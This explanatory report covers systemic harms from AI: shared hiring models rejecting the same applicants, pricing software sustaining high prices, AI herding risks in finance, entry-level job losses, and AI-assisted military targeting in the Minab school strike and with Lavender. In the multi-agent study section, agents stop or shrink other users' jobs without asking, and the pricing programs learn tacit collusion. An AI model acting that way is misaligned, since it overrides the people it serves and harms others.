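A benefit office can find its own mistakes by reviewing old cases, as Michigan eventually did. But even a thorough review would miss harms that come from many organisations using similar software at the same time, because each organisation's software works about as well as its owner expected. A job applicant might face the same error at every employer, or rival landlords might stop undercutting each other. Researchers understand these mechanisms fairly well, but they have documented much less damage from them than investigators found in the welfare cases.

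### The same mistake at every employer

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same system and it scores her the same way each time, the chance is one in five. The average qualified applicant gets two wrongful rejections either way, and an auditor at any one employer would find the same 20% error rate. Somebody would have to follow applicants from one employer to the next to notice that a fifth of qualified people get no offers.

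When many organisations use the same or similar AI systems, the same error can occur in all of them at once. This is called a correlated failure. Suppose ten employers use different systems that each wrongly reject one in five qualified applicants, and half of those errors come from a flaw that all ten systems share. About one qualified applicant in ten will then be rejected by all ten employers.

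One in ten million is an unfair baseline, though, because human recruiters' errors were never independent. Recruiters tend to favour the same universities and distrust the same gaps in a CV. Shared software probably makes this problem worse, but nobody knows by how much.

A shared hiring algorithm could also lower the quality of hiring overall, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

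Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own recruiters rank the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. Assume too that rankings further from the true order are less likely, as in the Mallows model, one of the models Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. If both firms rely on their recruiters, each firm's hire is worth 62.1 on average. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 63.8 and its rival's falls to 61.4. The rival then does better to switch too, which leaves both firms with 61.8, less than the 62.1 they started with.

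When two firms share one ranking of candidates, they lose the second look at the whole field that an independent ranking would give them. If the shared list puts the best candidate at the bottom, neither firm will hire her, but if the second firm had its own list, it might still spot her.

The loss in this example is only about half of 1%, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some algorithm with this effect exists for any level of human accuracy, provided that errors in the rankings meet two conditions. They didn't prove that such algorithms are common or that the loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems "to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". The harm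 to people whom every employer rejects is probably a bigger worry than a slightly worse average hire.

Employers may not avoid the problem by buying from different vendors, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people would probably also agree more often than chance.

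Kim's team then had 20 models rate real CVs and simulated 20 firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been poor candidates whom all 20 firms were right to reject.

Monoculture also had benefits in the same simulations. A firm with one vacancy will fill it either way, so a shared system mostly changes who gets jobs rather than how many people do. Applicants it ranked highly could choose among several offers, and those who found work got jobs they preferred. Sending out more applications also mattered less. With random rankings, applicants to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to find a job as applicants to one, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used one model.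 This would help people with little time to apply, unless the model ranked them low.

Newer tests show the same overlap in other kinds of work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. An agency that asks several models for a second opinion may therefore get much less protection against errors than it expects.

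*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three well-known models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from different questions, and an event that surprises everyone makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

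Nobody has yet documented systematic exclusion by language models in a real labour market. Derek Mobley's hundred or more rejections through Workday would fit the pattern, but no court has found that the software caused them. New York City requires employers to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues point out that few researchers have studied what happens when several firms use the same one.

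### High prices without an agreement

Competition keeps prices down because a shop that charges too much loses customers to a cheaper one. Sellers can avoid this by agreeing to keep prices high, which is illegal in most rich countries. Economists have worried for years that pricing software could also keep prices high, without any agreement for prosecutors to find.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had simple learning programs, usually two at a time, set prices in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of the long-run profit it estimated for each possible next price, given every combination of recent prices. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tried another at random, and updated the table with the result. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them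 to cooperate.

The pricing programs typically ended up with profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. To see why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned gradually to the high price, which made undercutting unprofitable. For example, suppose two shops each earn $200 a day at high prices and $100 a day when they compete. A shop that undercuts might earn $250 on the first day, but if a five-day price war follows, it makes $750 over the six days instead of $1,200.

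The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in a market that hardly changed, and a real shop could go bankrupt before its software finished learning. The programs also captured less of the possible extra profit with four sellers than with two.

The best field evidence that pricing software may weaken competition comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred from pricing patterns which stations had adopted the software. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only where both had adopted it. This fits with weakened competition, and is harder to explain if the software merely helped each owner predict demand. However, the researchers could not confirm which stations used the software or inspect how it worked.

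The most important legal case involves a more direct mechanism. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private lease data, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. A landlord with empty flats might normally cut the rent for fear of losing tenants to the building next door. She has less reason to do so if her software's advice already reflects the rents charged there. The government also objected to features that limited rent cuts and to meetings at which competitors shared sensitive information, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

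When RealPage settled in November 2025, it agreed to stop using competitors' private data to set rents and to stop training its models on data from active leases. It also accepted a court-approved monitor and, according to the law firm Reed Smith, agreed to help the government's case against landlords. Rico (2025) reports for the Associated Press that the company did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. The court approved the deal in May 2026, although the text of MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval "preliminary". Judges have also approved federal settlements with two large landlords, Greystar and LivCor. Greystar separately agreed to pay $50 million to settle a tenants' lawsuit.

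One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the settlement "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". Lawyers writing for landlords in Morris, Manning & Martin's *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) told them to carry on "mostly with business as usual". Both may understate the settlement's effect, since the software has lost its access to competitors' current leases. But the settlement does little about programs like those in Calvano's experiment, which needed only prices that any competitor could see.

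In December 2024, President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing algorithms cost tenants in affected flats an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. That would be well above the total of Robodebt's unlawful debts, and few tenants would have known they were overpaying. The estimate came from an administration that was suing RealPage, and no court has tested it. If the allegations are true, the harm was less accidental than in the experiment, because landlords knew that they and other landlords were handing over private data.

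### Trading programs that react to one another

Financial markets automated trading long before modern AI, and they provide an example of software that caused trouble only in combination. On 6 May 2010, an American fund company began to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

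The Dow Jones index briefly fell by almost 1,000 points, even though most of the trading programs had done roughly what their owners wanted. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices recovered most of their losses within about 20 minutes. That September, American regulators reconstructed these events in a report. Prosecutors later accused a trader in London of adding to the instability with fake orders.

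Knight Capital's collapse in August 2012 was a simpler failure. A technician forgot to install new code on one of the firm's eight servers, and customer orders that reached that server triggered an obsolete function, which sent millions of unwanted orders into the market. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Because Knight bore the loss itself and knew about the mistake within the hour, other brokers had an obvious reason to check their servers. A firm whose program adds slightly to a market-wide crash may never find out, and others bear most of the losses.

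AI could make such crashes more likely if many firms use similar models. Suppose 50 funds give the same news to models from the same three developers, and most of the models recommend selling the same bonds. Each fund may be acting sensibly, but their combined sales push the price down, which leads the models to recommend selling more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that firms could take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify the shock.

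These harms are mostly a forecast so far, as are those of autonomous drone swarms. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole financial system, but the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". In November, the committee still considered the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In a survey published in October, 80% of the responding firms had agents that supported decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These are shares of firms, not of transactions, so agents with broad autonomy could handle more than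 2% of transactions if a few large traders use them.

The Bank of England is testing for "herding" that could worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements run simulated markets with AI agents as portfolio managers. Jonathan Hall, who sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has also raised the possibility that trading agents could collude, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

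Ordinary savers could cause a similar problem. If a million people tell their AI agents to move money whenever another bank seems safer or pays more interest, a rumour could empty a bank in minutes, before its managers or regulators can respond. This could happen even if every agent followed its instructions correctly. Business Quarter also notes that nobody has settled who would compensate customers when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

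International regulators currently seem more worried about hackers. In August the chair of the Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, wrote to G20 finance ministers mainly about the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk. In June the board had proposed 12 practices for banks that adopt AI, covering their management and how they develop and use the technology. These should help a bank avoid an error like Knight's, but a bank that follows all 12 could still sell at the same moment as everyone else.

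Banks can also fail together because they depend on the same supplier. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes deeper connections between firms through "common technologies and providers". If 30 banks use one company's model to check payments, an outage at that company could delay payments at all 30, even if the model's judgements were correct. A bank that inspected only its own systems would not know how many others shared its supplier.

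### When everyone has their own agent

The teams of AI agents in Srinivasan's experiment had a common task, but agents that work for different people may have different goals for the same calendar or budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each serving one user, against a single coordinator agent that served everyone. The tests covered four simulated settings and up to five recent models, and the coordinators did better on average in all four settings.

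In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run more AI jobs overnight than their shared budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator completed work worth 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents managed 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they could not. As the number of users rose from 4 to 16, the share of agents running on GPT-5.6-sol that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models also often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, although the people whose jobs were stopped might not consider those runs successful.

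Another setting was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find places for urgent patients and rebook the routine patients they displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the coordinator using Opus 5 succeeded 85% of the time and the separate agents 70%. In 80% of the cases where the separate agents failed, at least one of them had all the relevant facts by the end. They often booked the urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

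Agents arranging group meals and trips often acted too early. One user in each group had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams of agents did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often paid before receiving it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases, blocking payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% succeeded, compared with about 46% when rerun unchanged.

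Better instructions raised the clinic agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the scenarios, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The clinic could give such instructions because it controlled the booking system. Nobody has that control over all the agents that might compete for concert tickets, rental flats or shares.

These were simulations and involved no real patients. They also had no comparison group in which people arranged things for themselves, though 16 people probably would not have matched the coordinator. The experiment is good evidence that separate agents can produce a poor result for the group, but it doesn't show that they do worse than the people they replace.

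### Fewer jobs for beginners

A junior programmer can apply elsewhere if one company uses AI instead of hiring her, but she has a bigger problem if most of her possible employers do so in the same year. To see whether this is happening, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers and ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could take over.

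Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. In July 2025, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Companies had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

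Some details suggest that AI is a cause. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where people mainly use it as a collaborator. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which is evidence against expensive borrowing as the cause.

But the case is far from proven. Without adjustments, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees cut this to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cut it to 8, which could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson's team notes that adjusting for degrees might also remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. Some of the divergence began before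 ChatGPT's release, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Later figures are mixed too. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated on 21 October 2026, reports that over the past year employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. In the least exposed fifth, it grew by 1.1% for young men but fell by 3.6% for young women. AI can do little of the work in those jobs, so something else probably caused the 3.6% fall, and it may also have contributed to the 5.4% fall among young women in the most exposed jobs.

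Other researchers have found little effect. In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no change in earnings or hours in occupations where many people used chatbots. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. Neither result contradicts the payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. People aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a large drop among them barely moves the average. The Danish and Yale studies used data from before the more capable agents of 2026.

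Even if AI caused the whole gap, it is not obvious how much of the gap to count as harm. A screening tool that wrongly rejects a qualified person harms her through an error, but when AI does a junior employee's work well at a lower price, somebody benefits. Suppose a company saves $50,000 a year this way and passes the saving on to its customers. The graduate it would have hired loses a salary and the customers gain the same amount, which economists would call a transfer. If she finds an equally good job six months later, she has lost $25,000 once, a transition cost. If she never gets into a comparable career, the harm to her is lasting, even though the economy may be richer overall.

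Past recessions suggest that graduates can take years to recover from a poor start in the job market. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap took about ten years to close. Graduates who miss out on jobs because of AI might recover sooner if the economy is otherwise strong, but they might also do worse, because AI continues to improve whereas recessions end.

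Another possible harm is a shortage of experienced workers, which no single employer has much reason to prevent because many companies hire people whom another company trained. If every company stops taking on beginners and expects to recruit experienced workers later, there will be too few to recruit in ten years. AI may be able to do the experienced workers' jobs by then, in which case there would be no shortage, but many more people would need other work. The payroll records show no sign of either outcome yet.

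For now, a tally of present harm should include the income young people lose while they look for comparable work, but not the whole 19% gap. AI may not have caused all of it, and some of the people AI affected will have found good jobs elsewhere.

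## Which side of the comparison does AI-assisted targeting belong to?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The missiles were almost certainly American. Officers had set the coordinates in advance, so the missiles were not autonomous weapons, but the US military was using AI software to help choose its targets. Anyone comparing embedded AI with autonomous weapons has to decide which side to count these deaths on, and there are enough of them to change the result.

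### How the software works

The Pentagon launched the American system, Maven, in 2017 with Google as a partner, but Google pulled out after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter opposing the work, as Democracy Now! recounts. The data company Palantir then took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts. Image-recognition models, which contractors trained on large amounts of drone and satellite footage, pick out objects such as vehicles. The Maven Smart System shows their results on one display with radar, satellite images and text from other sources.

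Suppose a drone films a road at night. A model marks a truck that resembles a missile launcher, and the display shows that somebody made a suspicious phone call from the same spot an hour ago. The truck goes onto a list of possible targets, which the software can help rank. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the next steps, based on the Pentagon's public demonstrations. An officer selects the target and compares the aircraft or missiles nearby by distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer can then order the attack in the same program and watch its effects on video.

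An autonomous weapon goes through similar steps in a different order:

| Step | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Software searches data from many sources | The weapon searches with its own sensors |
| Choosing one | Software ranks the options and a person approves a specific target | Software picks whatever matches a target profile |
| Attacking | A separate weapon goes to the approved target | The same weapon attacks at once |
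| Human decision | After the software has found the target | Before the software has found it |

The last row is the most important. An officer who uses Maven can look at a particular building, check who uses it and call off the strike, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon has approved only an area and a type of object. This difference matters little if the officer approves strikes without checking the targets.

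A building can also end up on a target list without image recognition. Armies keep files on bases and factories for decades, and software may only retrieve an old entry and move it up the list. This seems close to what happened in Minab, although accounts disagree.

### How a school became a target

The school building once stood inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating the two was built at some point between 2013 and 2016. Airwars (2026), a detailed record of the strike compiled by a group that documents civilian harm, brings together later press reports. According to leaks from a preliminary US inquiry, officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had worked out the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Reuters found years of photographs of the pupils online,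 and playground markings in recent satellite images.

An American intelligence analyst recorded the change years before the strike, but the military missed the note and its databases did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a worse account from CNN's sources. They said senior officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own targeting software. If they are right, the officials' conduct was closer to recklessness than to the negligence that an overlooked note suggests.

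Reviewers also had many targets to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites the Washington Post's report that the military added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before the war. It also had fewer people working to protect civilians. In March 2025, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response office and its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advised commanders on how to avoid civilian deaths. A larger staff might have spotted the playground. It is reasonable to suspect that the cuts contributed, but this is not established, since the leaked findings point to old data and poor communication.

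Teachers had just heard that the war had begun and were sending pupils home when the missiles arrived. Many parents had half an hour or less to reach the school. After the first explosion, staff moved some of the children into a prayer room, and the second missile hit it.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found that the missile was aimed at the school building, not the base next door. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The officers may still not have known the building was a school. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike said in March that the military had listed it as a factory and approved it as a target. In *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, lawyers at the Asser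 Institute, a Dutch research centre, argue that even a sincere mistake may not be much of a defence, because the failure to take precautions was so obvious that the people responsible could hardly deny accepting the risk.

The US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump said Iran had probably hit the school. Admiral Bradley Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American strike and described the school as part of an active base. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

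### How many people died

Published death tolls range from about 150 to 182. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths and later at least 175. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) also uses the later figure. The New Arab cites state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, 182 in total, but the 168 may be an earlier total mistaken for the number of children. In late March, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, still referred to a reported 168 deaths (OHCHR, *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026).

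The early figures were probably too high because about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first. On 9 April, after DNA tests, the Minab prosecutor lowered the toll to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports the UN mission's figure as at least 156, while EconoTimes reports it as 157.

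Airwars researchers looked for independent sources on each victim instead of relying on a government's list, and by October they had identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. This is the best figure available and is close to the prosecutor's, so little uncertainty remains about the toll. It is much less clear what AI had to do with the deaths.

### What Maven did

American officials have said openly that they used Maven in the Iran campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. According to The Decoder, the version in use included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

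The system's role in targeting this particular building is less clear. EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg found Maven had recommended the school site as a target. That is the most direct evidence against the software, but a recommendation could mean several things. Maven might have found the building in new images and wrongly classified it. It might also have passed on a target that officers had approved years earlier, which wouldn't require AI.

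Former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* favoured an explanation of the second kind. They said the base would have been on a list that Central Command had built over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised, and that people would have checked the targets again in the final day or two. They said AI was mostly used to find unknown or moving targets. However, they were describing the normal procedure, which evidently failed. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. The Asser Institute cites New York Times reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered part of Maven.

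David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, since American procedure requires a person to make it. But his remark does not settle whether the person who approved the missile strike did more than accept a recommendation from Maven.

The military's use of Maven in the campaign is therefore well established, and Bloomberg has reported that the system recommended the site. But nobody has shown that the school would have survived without Maven. American forces made a very similar mistake without modern AI in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had misidentified the building, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

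AI could more plausibly have mattered by speeding up the work. If Maven allowed officers to prepare 1,000 targets in a day instead of 100, they had less time for each, and an out-of-date entry was more likely to get through. But the military had been adding targets for years and was in a hurry for reasons unrelated to the software. Separating the effects of the software from those of the schedule would require the records of who checked the building and for how long.

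AI incident databases differ in how they treat this evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* says a "purportedly" AI-enabled system was "reportedly implicated" in the strike. The OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), a machine-written entry, says the system "directly contributed" to it. A researcher using the OECD database to count deaths would include the school as a clear case of harm from AI.

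### Earlier strikes in Syria and Somalia

The clearest account of Maven causing particular deaths concerns a much smaller attack. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, on which Shabibi relies, the software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

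A farm worker named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Manson's account is right, the strike would probably not have happened without Maven, because only Maven had detected the vehicle. That detection was correct, but if Barakat's story is true, a person then wrongly concluded that the vehicle was a threat.

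Airwars has tried to measure Maven's effect in Somalia, where the system arrived at an American base in December 2017, by comparing the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the results. Alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes in which civilians were reported dead or injured rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

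Most of the increase in deaths came from the number of strikes. The earlier strikes killed at least 0.39 civilians each on average. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the extra strikes and about 19 to a higher toll per strike. The higher toll per strike is weak evidence of anything, because one in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine, and a rise from one in seven to a little over one in five could easily be chance.

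Maven might have contributed to the extra strikes, since its purpose is to find more targets faster, but it can't have caused most of the escalation during President Trump's first year in office. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia that year, more than three times the number in the year before. Maven was present in Somalia for only the last weeks of that year, and Trump had changed the rules by then. In March 2017 he approved designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", so commanders no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks.

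Looser rules could also explain a higher toll per strike. Amnesty International alleged that attacks in October and November 2017, before Maven arrived, killed five civilians in one region of Somalia. The US command for Africa called Amnesty's conclusions incorrect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. Airwars' "before" period includes about eight months under the looser rules, while its "after" period falls entirely under them. Policy must therefore account for some of the difference between the periods, but nobody can say how much.

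The counts also vary by source. According to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), the US command had admitted only two civilian deaths in Somalia by February 2020, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139 since 2007. The newer analysis gives a minimum of 104 deaths for just four of those years, so Airwars must have found more deaths since then or changed what it includes. Part of the rise might come from better reporting if witnesses and journalists recorded the later strikes more thoroughly than the earlier ones.

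One could isolate Maven's effect by comparing strikes that used it with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. Comparing more recent strikes is even harder because the command stopped publishing its casualty estimates in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) notes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

Shabibi admits that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, he makes the more cautious claim that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm. The Somali figures support that claim but do not show that Maven increased harm.

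### Lavender

Maven mostly helps officers find objects, whereas Israel's Lavender helped officers find people, according to an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. They said the software had learned the features of known militants, such as patterns in their phone use and contacts, and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. People who scored above a threshold were listed as suspected militants. At its peak, early in the war that began in October 2023, the list contained as many as 37,000 names.

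Several of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mostly to make sure the target was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, the review would have taken 18,500 hours, or about nine years. The army had reportedly checked a sample and found that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people on it had little or no connection to a militant group, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

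The Israeli army denied the central allegation, saying it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said Israeli directives and international law require analysts to examine each target independently. The dispute remains open because the officers were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the software. But six people with direct experience gave broadly consistent accounts, and the army's description of its rules does not show that analysts followed them under pressure.

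Even if the officers were right about everything, the software would explain only part of the killing. They said that in the first weeks commanders had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that the army often bombed these militants at home, where their families were. People set those policies, which would have led to many of the same deaths even if the list had been perfectly accurate.

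### Embedded AI or an autonomous weapon?

Under the definitions used here, all these systems are embedded AI, since armies had target lists and approving officers long before Maven. The reported failures in Minab are also much more like Robodebt than like a drone picking the wrong object, because officers relied on old data, ignored warnings and handled cases faster than they could check them. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have addressed these failures. Bot Mutiny notes that the definition under discussion at the United Nations covers only a single system that both selects and strikes a target, so Maven would fall outside it.

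The case for grouping AI-assisted targeting systems with autonomous weapons is that an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds may not be exercising real judgment, and automation bias makes this likely even when the officer is conscientious. An army could also easily evade a definition that requires one machine to both select and attack targets, by using a separate program for each step and having a person click between them.

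In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer describes Minab as an example of a familiar danger of "semi-autonomous warfare", a term that falls between the two categories. The term fits Lavender as the officers described it, but it fits Minab only if the software had a real part in choosing the school.

It would be better to measure the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers stop. If they stop 80 out of 100, the software is an adviser, but if they stop only two, it is close to autonomous, regardless of the official procedure. The share of all recommendations that they reject is a poor substitute, because a low rejection rate may just mean that most of the recommendations are correct. An army could estimate the share of errors stopped by planting known civilian buildings in a practice list, much as airports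 test their luggage screeners. Neither the US nor the Israeli military has published anything of the kind.

The three cases could have different results on this test. Lavender's reviewers would have stopped few errors if they only checked whether the target was a man. In Barisha, a commander made a real decision about a vehicle, but did so with little time and perhaps because the software had drawn attention to it. If Semafor's sources are right, several people could have examined the building in Minab over many years, and the failure was mainly theirs.

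### Could these tools protect civilians?

Defenders of the technology think Minab is an argument for more AI. A person may not find an old note among thousands of files, but software could search all of them, compare the coordinates with school listings and flag a playground in a satellite image. After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Palantir sells the system, but the argument doesn't depend on its good faith, because a program that checks a list for schools would help if it found even some of those that people would miss.

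Proposing targets is a harder task for software. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models are probably much better. But even correctly identifying a truck does not establish who is driving it, which may explain what happened to the men in Barisha.

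Better accuracy could also coincide with more civilian deaths. Suppose an air force attacks 100 targets a month and 4% of them are mistakes. It then buys software that cuts the error rate to 2% but finds targets so quickly that the air force attacks 300 a month. Mistaken strikes rise from four to six a month. Whether this is worse overall depends on what the other strikes achieve. If they shorten the war, they might save more civilians than they kill, but that would be very hard to demonstrate, and nobody has done so for Maven or Lavender.

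The accounts of Minab give another reason for doubt. CNN's sources said the targeting software already displayed warnings that the intelligence was old. A better warning system would have helped only if officers had been willing to delay a strike because of a warning.

### What the choice does to the death counts

For autonomous weapons, the most reliable count is the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. For civilian uses of embedded AI, no total exists, because the courts described suicides after Robodebt without counting them, and nobody knows how many patients died after an automated system refused them care. Suppose, for illustration, that the civilian total is 50.

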